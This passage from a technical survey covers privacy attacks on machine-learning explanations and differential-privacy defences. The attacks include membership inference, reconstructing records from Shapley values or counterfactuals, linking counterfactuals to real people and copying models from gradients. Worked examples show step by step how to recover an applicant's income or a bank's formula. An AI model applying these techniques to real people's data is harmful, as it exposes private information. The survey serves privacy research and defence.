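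Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack reached an AUC of 0.679 on applications for home equity loans (HELOC), using counterfactuals from CCHVAE, a method that searches with a generative model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack found 5.13% of members, whereas guessing would find 1%. If half the people tested were members, about 84% of those flagged would be members, but the share would be far lower if members were rare. In several settings with census and diabetes data, the attack was close to guessing.

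*Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the distance attack with four other counterfactual methods on four datasets. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the AUC was between 0.47 and 0.51. On HELOC it never exceeded 0.48, so Pawelczyk and colleagues' result may depend heavily on the counterfactual method or the model.

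None of these figures measures marginal leakage, the amount that explanations add to what a model's outputs already leak. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, measured it for a model that predicts from brain signals (EEG) whether a person's eyes are open. They trained shadow models on the target's outputs, with and without counterfactuals, then trained a classifier to recognise members from the shadow models' outputs.

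Counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. Precision, the share of flagged records that really are members, rose only from 70% to 71%. The attack therefore found more members, but a record it flagged was hardly more likely to be one. Ezzeddine and colleagues don't report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

The attack without counterfactuals was only 26% accurate on one model with differentially private training, but this doesn't prove that the model was safe. An attacker who reversed every answer would have been right 74% of the time.

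### Attacking without access to the model

A bank can limit how many counterfactuals each customer requests, but an attacker might collect those the bank has sent to many customers. Babaei and colleagues tested an attacker who has such a collection and 500 reference records from the same population, but never queries the model.

Their attack treats the counterfactuals as synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, and combines six existing attacks on such data. One of them, DOMIAS, scores each record by the ratio

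p_G(x) / p_R(x)

where p_G(x) is the density of counterfactuals around x and p_R(x) is the density of reference records there. If 3% of the counterfactuals but only 1% of the reference records are close to the applicant's data, the ratio is about 3, which suggests that her record helped to shape the counterfactuals. This is plausible for a method such as NICE, which builds each counterfactual by copying values from a nearby training record.

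The table compares this attack with the distance attack, which needs to query the model. Each range covers the four counterfactual methods. The true-positive rates are at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Data | AUC: distance | AUC: collection only | True positives: distance | True positives: collection only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.50–0.65 | 0.60–0.69 | 0.9–2.3% | 1.1–2.9% |
| HELOC | 0.47–0.48 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.4–1.5% | 0.9–4.7% |
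| Adult | 0.49–0.50 | 0.51 | 0.9–1.4% | 0.7–3.1% |
| ACS Income (newer census data) | 0.50–0.51 | 0.51 | 0.2–1.4% | 1.3–1.8% |

The attack without model access worked only on COMPAS when judged by AUC, but its highest true-positive rate was on HELOC, where it found 4.7% of members with an AUC of just 0.53. The counterfactual method in that test returned training records, so anyone who knew this could identify those people as members without a sophisticated attack.

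Babaei and colleagues conclude that realistic counterfactuals leak more. But the highest AUC, 0.69 on COMPAS, came from Wachter and colleagues' method, which never reproduced a training record in these tests.

The researchers' choice of non-members may have inflated the COMPAS results. The data have only eight features, and many people have identical records. The researchers removed any non-member whose record matched a training record, which would leave non-members with more unusual data than members. An attack could then succeed partly by flagging typical people as members. Running the same attack with only the reference records would show how much of its success comes from the counterfactuals.

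### How fast confidence falls

*Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to guide a membership attack on images. The attacker uses an explanation to rank the parts of an image by importance, disturbs the most or least important parts, and records how the model's confidence falls. A classifier then decides from the sequence of confidence values whether the image was in the training set. According to *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026), the disturbances should leave the model less confident about training images than about others.

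Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack had an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 on CIFAR-100 across seven explainers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 2.2% to 3.7% of members, 22 to 37 times as many as random guessing would.

Part of this success doesn't come from explanations. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that divided images into segments and disturbed them without using an explanation, and it still did much better than older attacks. Subtracting this version's AUC from that of the full attack gives the marginal leakage from explanations. In a hypothetical case where an older attack had an AUC of 0.75, the version without explanations 0.88 and the full attack 0.92, the marginal leakage would be 0.04, and the other 0.13 of the improvement would come from the better attack method.

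Ben Hmida and colleagues' tests of the attack also suggest that the explanation may contribute only modestly. They used a version that includes loss trajectories, which record how an image's loss changes during training. On CIFAR-100, this version found between 15.7% and 16.5% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate with each of the seven explainers. The explainers produce very different maps, so the results would probably vary more if the explanation supplied most of the signal.

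### Fifteen explainers compared

Ben Hmida and colleagues also built an attack that uses only explanations. They trained a shadow model, computed explanations for its training images and for other images, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then applied the classifier to the target model's explanations to predict which images were in its training data.

The table gives the share of training-set members that each attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Guessing would find 0.1%. In the "separate data" column, the attacker's shadow model and the target shared no training images. In the other DeepLeak columns, the attacker had a fifth of the target's training images.

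| Explainer | CIFAR-10: Shokri | CIFAR-10: Liu | CIFAR-10: DeepLeak | CIFAR-10: DeepLeak, separate data | CIFAR-100: Liu | CIFAR-100: DeepLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.2% | 4.1% | 10.4% | 5.7% | 16.3% | 6.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 15.8% | 6.8% |
| SHAP | 0.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 15.7% | 11.8% |
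| LIME | 0.1% | 4.0% | 10.3% | 4.6% | 16.3% | 10.5% |

LIME and SmoothGrad clearly leaked membership information in these tests, even with separate data, so Shokri and colleagues' earlier failure to attack them doesn't show that either method is safe. DeepLeak beat Liu and colleagues' attack for most explainers on CIFAR-10, but for only two of seven on CIFAR-100. The comparison is uneven because Liu and colleagues' attacker also uses the model's predictions.

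Leakage varied far more across the full set of 15 explainers, all at their default settings. Anchors, which looks for a few features that are enough to determine the prediction, exposed 45% of members on CIFAR-10, 43% on CIFAR-100 and 81% on the traffic signs in GTSRB. Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, never exposed more than 1.1%. Anchors leaked the most on two of the three datasets without using gradients, even though Ben Hmida and colleagues call gradient-based methods the most vulnerable.

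These figures describe a favourable case for the attacker. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran each attack with 20 random seeds and reported the best result, whereas a real attacker may not know which run worked best on the target. The GTSRB test had only 1,500 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% is only one or two false positives, and one more could change the result considerably.

The choice of non-members may also affect the results. A first version of the attack found at most 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10 when the shadow model's training and test images came from the same distribution. The stronger version learned from non-members whose distribution differed from that of the members. If the target's members and non-members also differed in this way, the classifier might have learned partly to recognise types of images rather than membership.

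An attack that uses only explanations shows what they reveal on their own. It doesn't measure marginal leakage either, because the prediction might already reveal the same information.

### Global surrogates

A bank that publishes a simple model to explain its main one can reveal which borrowers were in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues report that Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti found such a global surrogate can be more vulnerable to membership inference than the model it imitates. The leakage depended on how closely the surrogate followed the original model and how much it overfitted. An overfitted decision tree, for example, might have a branch that fits only one past borrower.

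Once the bank has published the tree, attackers can test as many records as they like on their own computers. Limits on queries to the bank no longer help, and the bank can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Who is most exposed

People with unusual data are often easier to identify. Shokri and colleagues measured this for explanations that list the most influential training records. These lists contain only training records, so the attack produces no false positives. The researchers requested an explanation for each training record and checked whether the record appeared in it.

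| Group | Share of the data | Revealed by the top record | Revealed by the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and fish photographs: all | 100% | 16% | 24% |
| Photographs of birds | 0.6% | 64% | 84% |
| Hospital: all patients | 100% | 33% | 63% |
| Children under 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% |
| Adult: all people | 100% | 10% | 21% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 21% | 40% |
| Black people | 10% | 9% | 16% |
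| People under 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% |

The bird photographs show birds eating fish and are labelled "fish". A model can't learn to label them this way from typical fish photographs, so it depends heavily on the few photographs like them. The figure for children comes from only about four records in each training set of 2,000.

Belonging to a small group doesn't always increase the risk. Almost nobody under 20 in the Adult data earned more than $50,000, so the model could predict their income from their age, largely without memorising individuals. These results concern influence-based explanations, but Oksuz and colleagues note that outliers and difficult records have also repeatedly been easier to identify in attacks on other types of explanation.

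Average accuracy hides this risk, and the true-positive rate can too. Suppose that 100 of a bank's 10,000 past borrowers have very unusual finances. An attacker is certain, correctly, that 80 of them were in the training data, and tosses a coin for everybody else. In a test on the 10,000 borrowers and 10,000 non-members, the attack is only 50.2% accurate, and its true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate is 0.8%. Only separate figures for the unusual borrowers would show that 80% of them are exposed. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how leakage varies between records.

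Some attacks target only records that seem especially easy to identify, as in the work of Ma and colleagues, which Oksuz and colleagues review. This makes the attack more precise but covers fewer people, so its success rate can't be compared directly with that of an attack on everyone.

Overfitting is another common risk factor. Shokri and colleagues found that their attacks became more accurate the longer they trained the target model. But a model that generalises well isn't necessarily safe. Ben Hmida and colleagues raised a CIFAR-100 model's accuracy on new images from 45% to 80% and repeated their attack. For Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, the share of members the attack found fell from 18% to 6%. For the other six explainers, the share changed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

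## Reconstructing personal data from explanations

Reconstruction can expose people in the training data and, as Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) point out, people who queried the model. Some explanations include another person's record. Others contain only scores, and the attacker has to calculate the record from them.

### Explanations that contain real people's records

A counterfactual explainer can explain a loan refusal by showing a similar applicant who got the loan. Picking a real applicant from the training data is faster than inventing one and guarantees a realistic example. However, Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) showed in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* that the recipient may be able to identify that person. They call this an explanation linkage attack.

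*Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) gives the example of Lisa, who is 21, single, lives in Brussels and earns $50,000, and whom a bank refuses a loan. The most similar person whom the model accepts is Fiona, who is 24, single, lives in Antwerp and earns $60,000. Lisa is told that she would have got the loan if she had been three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more.

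Lisa applies these changes to her own details and gets the profile of a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp who earns $60,000. The explanation doesn't mention relationship status, so the woman must be single, like Lisa. If Lisa also has a list of the people in the bank's data with their ages, sexes and cities, and Fiona is the only 24-year-old woman in Antwerp on it, Lisa learns Fiona's income and relationship status.

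Facts such as age, sex and city are called quasi-identifiers because together they can identify a person whom none of them would identify alone. Goethals cites an estimate that postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of people in the United States. But the attack's success depends on the list of people Lisa has. Antwerp has many 24-year-old women, so a voter roll would not be enough unless she also knew which of them were in the bank's data. She might be able to find that out through membership inference.

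The explainers NICE (in its basic setting) and FACE return real records as counterfactuals. Explainers that generate synthetic counterfactuals are safer, but some start from a real record and may barely change it. Goethals and colleagues propose making the counterfactual less specific so that it fits several people.

An attacker can also collect records in bulk. Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, did this with DiCE on heart-disease and census data. They set DiCE to choose its counterfactuals from the training data, so every counterfactual it returned was a real record. The attack missed only people whom DiCE never chose because they were too far from anyone with the opposite prediction. The researchers ran the attack once per training record, or over 26,000 times for the full census data. This took at most about an hour on an ordinary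 computer. The risk comes from having DiCE choose real records, since it can also generate artificial counterfactuals.

Their other attack targets individual conditional expectation (ICE), which draws one chart per feature and one line per training record. Each line shows how the model's prediction for that person would change if the feature changed. The charts don't mark anyone's true values, but at the true value each of a person's lines must show their actual prediction. Suppose the loan applicant's record is in the training data and each chart has three points:

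| Feature | First point | Second point | Third point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £20,000: 0.25 | £30,000: **0.35** | £45,000: 0.50 |
| Debt | £4,000: 0.47 | £8,000: 0.39 | £10,000: **0.35** |
| Years in job | 1: 0.23 | 3: 0.29 | 5.1: **0.35** |

The only score that appears on all three lines is 0.35, so she earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has been in her job for 5.1 years. The attack needs exactly one match per feature, so it would fail if the last chart also had a point at seven years, where the score would also be 0.35.

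The attack therefore works best on models that give many different scores. Müssener and colleagues recovered a large share of the records from neural networks, few from random forests, and none from decision trees that output only 0 or 1. The attacker must also know which lines belong to the same person, which a printed chart might not show.

The study's abstract names SHAP and LIME as well as DiCE, but the study provides no evidence that SHAP or LIME reveals whole training records. Müssener and colleagues couldn't construct an extraction attack on SHAP, and LIME isn't among the seven explainers they studied.

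An attacker could also guess records and test each one with a membership attack. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) warns that enough counterfactual queries would let an attacker reconstruct training data this way. But a form with ten fields and ten possible answers to each has ten billion possible records. Help Net Security's *The privacy panic around machine learning is overblown* also calls reconstruction from the finished model alone far more difficult than attacks with extra access. The search becomes practical if the attacker already knows nine of the fields, which leaves ten candidates.

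### Working backwards from Shapley values

With feature attributions, the person most at risk is often the one whose case the bank is explaining. Shapley values, which SHAP computes or estimates, are especially easy to reverse. The calculation that revealed the loan applicant's income works for any linear model with independent features. A feature with value x and weight w gets the Shapley value

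s = w(x − mean), so x = mean + s/w

Suppose a lender's model adds 0.5 for every £10,000 of income, and the average income is £40,000. A customer whose Shapley value for income is 1.0 then earns £40,000 + (1.0/0.5) × £10,000 = £60,000.

The attacker can work out the weight and the average from two invented applications. Suppose an income of £20,000 gets a Shapley value of −1.0 and an income of £50,000 gets +0.5. The Shapley value rises by 1.5 over £30,000, so the weight is 0.5 per £10,000. The Shapley value is zero at £40,000, so that is the average. With these two numbers, the attacker can work out any customer's income from her explanation.

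Toma and Kikuchi, in *Mitigation and Evaluation the Risk of Feature Inference Attack*, proved that this kind of recovery is exact for a linear model if the attacker can query at least one more record than there are features. They confirmed it on the Adult census data, where an attacker with 1,600 records recovered all 14 features with a 100% success rate. The attacker also has to use the right method. On a small artificial dataset, a linear attack on a linear model made no errors, but a decision tree trained to do the same job was off by 1.00 on average, for features with a standard deviation of about 1.

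Even in a simple model, an attacker may not be able to recover every feature exactly. The loan applicant's Shapley value for years in her job is 0.06, the average number of years counted is three and the weight is 0.03, so the formula gives 3 + 0.06/0.03 = 5. But the bank counts no more than five years, so the attacker learns only that she has been in her job for at least five years.

Rounding Shapley values protects features with small weights, so the features that matter most to the decision remain the most exposed. If income has a weight of 0.5 per £10,000 and the lender rounds to one decimal place, the attacker can still work out the £60,000 customer's income to within £1,000. If the weight were 0.01 per £10,000, the margin would be £50,000 either way.

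### Attacks on commercial explanation services

Most commercial models aren't linear, so an attacker has to approximate this calculation. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tested how well this approximation works with explanations from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They trained their own models on six public datasets, deployed them on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and ran IBM's explanation software on their own computer. They therefore tested real explanation tools without attacking real customers of those services.

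The attacker first learns from their own queries how Shapley values relate to features. They then get hold of a customer's explanation, perhaps because she posted it on social media or because the bank sent it to an outside firm for analysis. Luo and colleagues tested two levels of knowledge:

- An **informed attacker** has records of similar people. They request an explanation for each record and train a small neural network to turn explanations back into records.
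- An **uninformed attacker** has no such records and submits random inputs. To estimate a customer's income, they find the inputs whose Shapley values for income are closest to hers and average the incomes in those inputs. If these incomes cover more than 40% of the possible range, the attacker gives no estimate.

After 100 queries, the informed attacker's average error was about 10% of a feature's range. If incomes ran from zero to £100,000, an error of that size would be £10,000. The uninformed attacker's average error was 14% on the features they estimated. Further queries reduced the errors only slightly, but let the uninformed attacker estimate more features. The table shows the share of features they could estimate after 1,000 queries.

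| Data and model | IBM | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, neural network | 88% | 93% | 98% |
| Bank marketing, random forest | 41% | 42% | 49% |
| Credit card, neural network | 64% | 69% | 80% |
| Credit card, random forest | 39% | 40% | 59% |

Luo and colleagues call this share the success rate, but it counts every estimate, however inaccurate. Neural networks were more exposed than random forests because their outputs change more smoothly. The services only approximate Shapley values, but that offered little protection. In one test on the credit-card data, replacing rough approximations with exact values raised the share only from 47% to 48%.

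As in the linear case, important features leaked most. For a neural network trained on the credit-card data, the informed attacker's error was 6% of the range for the feature most closely correlated with the model's output, and 28% for one with almost no correlation.

Luo and colleagues also tried the informed attack on other explainers, using a neural network trained on Adult. They compared the attack with guesses drawn at random from the population.

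| Source of the estimate | Average error, as a share of the range |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 7.7% |
| DeepLIFT | 15.3% |
| LIME | 18.8% |
| Random guess | 19.3% |

The attack on Shapley values also beats always guessing the median, which is usually more accurate than guessing at random. The median's error is at least half that of random guessing, so at least 9.7% here. Luo and colleagues didn't test an attacker who sees only the prediction, so they didn't measure how much more the explanations leak. The difference is probably large, since a single score can hardly determine 14 features.

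Luo and colleagues designed the attack for Shapley values, so the LIME result doesn't show that LIME is safe. *差分プライバシーを保証したモデル説明DPGD-Explainに対するレコード再構築リスクの実験評価* (Toma and Kikuchi, 2024) describes LIME as vulnerable to similar attacks.

Luo and colleagues later withdrew a theorem that had motivated the informed attack, because its proof contained an error. They now rely on the observation that no two records in their experiments had the same explanation. This won't hold for every model. In the loan model, an applicant with six years in the job gets the same Shapley values as an otherwise identical applicant with nine, so no attacker could use those values to tell them apart.

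These attacks work even if the customer's record was never in the training data, so methods that stop a model from memorising that data may not help. One such method is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and is commonly used to reduce overfitting. Luo and colleagues found that dropout usually made their attacks more accurate, because it smoothed the model. IBM's demonstration prints the customer's data next to the scores, so anyone who stole such a report could read the data without having to reconstruct it.

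### Images

A heatmap also shows roughly where things are in the picture. Oksuz and colleagues describe how Zhao and colleagues used this information in 2021 to reconstruct images. The attacker has a separate set of images and can query the model. They use these to train a network to rebuild an image from its prediction and heatmap, then apply the network to the prediction and heatmap of somebody else's image. They might have intercepted that prediction and heatmap or taken them from a breached database.

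The heatmaps gave better reconstructions than predictions alone. A network that preserved the heatmap's two-dimensional layout did better than one that flattened it into a list, so the position of the scores is informative as well as their size. Giving the attacker a separate heatmap for each class increased the risk further. Withholding heatmaps didn't fully remove the risk, because Zhao and colleagues could still improve their reconstructions by training a substitute explainer on the model's predictions.

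Two explanations of the same image can reveal far more than either one alone. If a service returns both the input gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, an attacker can divide the second by the first to get the exact value of every pixel where the gradient isn't zero. This attack requires no training and no knowledge of the model.

The victim's loss of privacy is harder to measure when the reconstruction is approximate. A blurred face may still be recognisable despite a low similarity score, and a high score may come mostly from an accurate background. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend also testing whether the reconstruction identifies the person or reveals a sensitive attribute.

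### Attributes and relationships that the form leaves out

A bank that leaves race and sex out of its model may still reveal them in its explanations. Duddu and Boutet (2022), whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, trained classifiers to infer these attributes from feature attributions. They tested models that used the sensitive attribute and models built without it. Across four datasets and four types of model, the classifiers inferred the attribute more accurately from explanations than from predictions. Giving the attacker both didn't reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

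The information comes from other features that are related to the missing one. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are women, and the form doesn't ask for sex. If 60% of the women and 30% of the men get a negative score for years in the job, an applicant with a negative score is a woman with probability

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 67%

Two applicants may have the same predicted score of 0.35, one because she recently changed jobs and the other because he has large debts, but their explanations will differ.

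But in a dataset where two-thirds of the people are men, an attacker who always guesses "man" is right 67% of the time. An attacker who already knew how long each applicant had been in their job could also make much the same guess without seeing an explanation. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing attribute inference with both kinds of guess.

Explanations can also reveal private links between people in the training data. Some models learn from a graph, such as a network of friends or payments. *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* reports that attackers rebuilt the training graph substantially better when they had feature explanations.

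### Copying the model

A copied model makes attacks on personal data easier because the attacker can query it for free and without the bank noticing. The attackers Luo and colleagues describe would normally pay for each query, but they could practise on a copy instead if they also had suitable reference records for computing Shapley values.

Gradients make copying easy. In the loan model, a query with the applicant's own data returns a score of 0.35 and gradients of 0.01, −0.02 and 0. Near her data, the formula must therefore be

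0.25 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt

A second query, for someone with three years in the job, gives a gradient of 0.03 for that feature and the formula

0.10 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt + 0.03 × years in job

The two formulas give the same value at five years in the job, since 0.10 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.25. With two queries, the attacker has recovered the bank's whole formula, including the point where extra years stop counting.

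According to Oksuz and colleagues, Milli and colleagues needed only 10 gradient queries to build a copy that read handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. For a ReLU network with d input features and one hidden layer of h units, Milli and colleagues proved that about h log h gradient queries are enough under certain conditions, whereas the number of label queries needed is at least proportional to d × h. Larger models take more queries, but gradients still reduced the number by a factor of roughly ten on two larger image networks.

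These comparisons count queries but ignore how much information each answer contains. For a standard 28 × 28 image of a digit, a label is one of ten digits, while a gradient contains 784 numbers. A bank that limits customers to ten queries a day may therefore be poorly protected if each answer includes a gradient.

Counterfactuals help an attacker copy a model because each one lies just across the decision boundary from the original input. The attack in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) trains a copy of the model on the attacker's inputs and the counterfactuals the service returns. Oksuz and colleagues report that, after 1,000 queries on the Adult dataset, the copy agreed with the original model about 93% of the time. The attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own.

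These experiments measured how closely the copies matched the originals, not how much personal data an attacker could then recover. A copy that captures the main effect of each feature may be enough to attack a customer's explanation. Membership inference needs a closer copy, because one that is right 93% of the time may not reproduce the small differences the attack relies on.

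## Differential privacy for explanations

Differential privacy adds random noise to a computation to limit how much an attacker can learn about any one person's record. Like a robustness certificate, this limit holds whatever method the attacker uses.

Let M be a randomised computation on a dataset, such as training a model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

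Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the output would have been almost as likely without that person's record. Setting both ε and δ to zero would hide everyone perfectly, but then the output could not depend on the data.

The allowance δ has to be tiny. A bank that published the record of one randomly chosen customer out of 1,000 would meet the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, because each customer's chance of exposure is 0.1%. Researchers therefore aim for a δ below one divided by the number of records, often 10⁻⁵ or less.

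### What ε means for an attacker

*What does ε-differential privacy mean?* explains ε through Bayes' rule. If δ = 0, seeing the output can raise an attacker's odds that a record was in the training set by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 50% certain, which is odds of 1 to 1, can reach odds of at most 2.72 to 1, or 73% certainty.

If S is the set of outputs that would lead an attacker to flag a record, the same definition limits the attacker's true-positive rate to e^ε times the false-positive rate.

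| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% | Highest true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |

A bank can also calculate ε from the risk it will accept, as *Prior-itizing Privacy* (Kazan and Reiter, 2023) proposes for agencies that publish data. If the bank will let an attacker's certainty rise from 50% to 60%, the odds may grow by a factor of 1.5, so ε can be at most 0.41.

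Many companies use much larger values of ε. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024) describes a Google guideline that treats an ε of up to 1 as strong protection and up to 10 as a practical compromise. It also cites Lowy and colleagues, who found that a model with an ε of 7 or more can still resist existing membership attacks. The guarantee allows for an attacker who knows almost the entire training set, and real attackers seldom do. But at ε = 8 the proof rules out very little, so the bank is relying on today's attacks failing.

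### Private training

The usual way to train a model privately is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, ordinary training computes a gradient for each record in a small batch and moves the model's weights in the average direction. These are gradients with respect to the weights, not the input gradients that serve as explanations. DP-SGD replaces the average with

(1/L) × [Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise]

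where L is the number of records in the batch and gᵢ is the gradient for record i. The division clips every gradient to a length of at most C. If C = 1, a typical borrower's gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is, while an unusual borrower's gradient of length 10 shrinks to 1. No borrower can then move the sum by more than 1, and normal noise with a standard deviation of σC hides a contribution of that size.

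Each step uses up some privacy, and accounting software works out the total. In one experiment from *Interpretable and Differentially Private Predictions* (Harder, Bauer and Park, 2019), 20 passes through a set of images, in batches of 500 with σ = 1.3, gave ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

The bank can use the trained model freely because of post-processing, the property that anything computed from a differentially private output keeps the same guarantee, provided the computation doesn't use the private data again. An input gradient needs only the model and the applicant's form, so even a million gradient explanations reveal no more about the training records than the model's (ε, δ) allows. This guarantee covers membership attacks that use the size of the explanation scores and attacks that combine explanations with predictions.

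### When the explainer reads private data

Many explainers do use private data again. SHAP needs reference applicants, who are often past customers. NICE copies values from training records into its counterfactuals, and influence functions rank the training records themselves. Even Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals depend on how widely each feature varies in the data. Private training doesn't protect these further uses of the data, so the bank has to give the explainer public or invented data, or add noise to the explainer as well.

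The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one person's record can change the output. Suppose an explanation has 20 scores, each the average of 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, with one number for each private reference record. Replacing a record can change its number in each average by at most 2, so each score changes by at most 0.002. The total sensitivity over the 20 scores is 0.04.

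The Laplace mechanism adds noise to each score, drawn from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε, so for ε = 0.1 it is 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. More than a third of the scores would be wrong by over 0.4, when scores only range from −1 to 1. With 40,000 reference records, the noise would have a scale of 0.01 and most explanations would still be readable.

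The privacy loss also grows with every explanation. Under basic composition, the values of ε add up, so 100 such explanations have a total ε of 10. A standard but more complicated theorem gives a total of about 5.9 if the bank accepts δ = 10⁻⁵. To keep the total at 0.1 under basic composition, the bank would have to use ε = 0.001 for each of the 100 explanations, and the noise would have a scale of 40.

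The privacy losses from repeated requests must be added together because an attacker could average the answers to reduce the noise. Averaging 100 copies of the same explanation, each with fresh noise, would remove nine-tenths of it. The bank can prevent this by storing its first answer and sending it again, which adds no privacy loss.

### Reusing earlier explanations

Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, extended this idea to applicants who are merely similar. Their explanations resemble LIME's but rely on m private reference records. For an applicant z, the explainer looks for the list of scores φ that minimises

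(1/m) Σₓ α(‖x − z‖) × (φ · (x − z) − f(x))²

where x runs over the reference records and the weight α is smaller for records farther from z. The explainer starts with a guess for φ and improves it step by step, adding normal noise to the gradient at each step.

The weight α must fall quickly enough with distance from z to limit each record's effect. For a record at distance d, the gradient can be as large as 2αd(d + 1). Patel and colleagues therefore require α to be at most c/(2d(d + 1)) for some constant c, so no record can change the average gradient by more than c/m.

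They save budget in three ways:

- **Copying.** If the bank has already computed an explanation for someone very close to z, it sends the same explanation again at no cost. It never copies a copy, because small differences could then build up.
- **A better start.** Otherwise, the explainer begins with whichever earlier explanation fits z best. Choosing it costs a little privacy, but the search then needs fewer noisy steps.
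- **A free final phase.** When the budget runs out, the people whose cases the bank has already explained become the new reference set. Their earlier explanations supply approximate predictions for them, so the explainer no longer needs the private records. By post-processing, it can answer any number of further requests.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on census records, film reviews and face photographs. The table shows the average error that privacy added to the quantity being minimised, for 1,000 explanations, each computed from scratch, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

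| Data | Reference records | Added error, ε = 0.01 | Added error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 12,156 | 0.014 | 0.0022 |
| Film reviews | 8.8 million | 0.0027 | 0.00043 |
| Census | 1.5 million | 0.0057 | 0.00026 |

On the film reviews at ε = 0.1, the five most influential words included an average of 3.9 of LIME's top five. These results are good, but two of the datasets are very large. In theory, the error grows roughly in proportion to √n/(mε), where n is the number of features and m is the number of reference records, so a lender with a few thousand records would get much less accurate explanations.

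To test how much privacy budget their method saves, Patel and colleagues requested 4,500 explanations on each of two datasets, with a limit of 300 steps per explanation. The census explanations took 121 steps on average, and only 73 of the 4,500 reached the limit. The privacy budget an explanation uses grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so 121 steps use a little under two-thirds as much as 300. A more aggressive version took only 43 steps and gave explanations of similar quality, although it lacks a general proof of accuracy. The first 100 or so requests accounted for most of the privacy budget used. The phase that uses no further budget then answered another 4,500 requests, with larger errors.

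Explanations for applicants with unusual data use more of the privacy budget, because the bank has few similar explanations to reuse. Explanations of overfitted models also use more. In samples of 500 people from a region where one model had overfitted, an average of 87 explanations needed the full computation, compared with 58 for a model that hadn't overfitted.

Protecting the reference records gives the training records little protection. One training record could, in principle, change the model's outputs for all m reference records at once. So if the bank trained its model without differential privacy, the ε for the training data is on the order of m times the original. With 1,000 reference records and ε = 0.1, that is around 100, which gives no meaningful protection. If both sets of records are sensitive, the bank also needs to train the model with differential privacy.

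### Private counterfactuals

A counterfactual is differentially private with respect to the training data if the explainer uses only a differentially private model and public information. For example, the bank could run Wachter and colleagues' search on a privately trained model and take the typical spread of incomes from published statistics.

Methods that learn what realistic applicants look like need a private generator too. Yang and colleagues (2022) proposed one based on the functional mechanism, which adds noise to the function that training minimises instead of to each training step. Once the generator is private, the bank can use it to produce any number of counterfactuals.

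According to Oksuz and colleagues, Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that training a model with differential privacy may move its decision boundary, making the changes that explanations recommend harder for people to carry out.

### Models that explain themselves

Harder and colleagues avoid a separate explainer by training a model whose weights people can read. For each class k, the model has M linear formulas, and the score for the class is

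f_k(x) = Σₘ sₘ(x) × (wₘ · x + bₘ)

The shares sₘ(x) add up to 1, and the formula with the highest value gets the largest share. In most cases one formula's share is close to 1, so its weights explain the decision. For pictures of clothing, the weights look like a blurry prototype of a coat or a sandal. The weights are trained with differential privacy, so the bank could publish every prototype with no further privacy loss. The prototypes also show how the model recognises each class in general, which an explanation of one case can't do.

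The model has to stay small because the noise affects every weight. Using more formulas per class can increase accuracy without privacy, but in a private model it reduces accuracy beyond a certain number. For images, Harder and colleagues also used a random projection to compress each input to 300 numbers, which left fewer weights to protect.

On handwritten digits, the model was 94.2% accurate at ε = 2 and 91.8% at ε = 0.5. Private neural networks reached about 95% and 92%, and an ordinary network reached 99%. On 100,140 hospital records, accuracy fell from 82.8% without privacy to 82.0% at ε = 1.5 and 79.8% at ε = 0.2.

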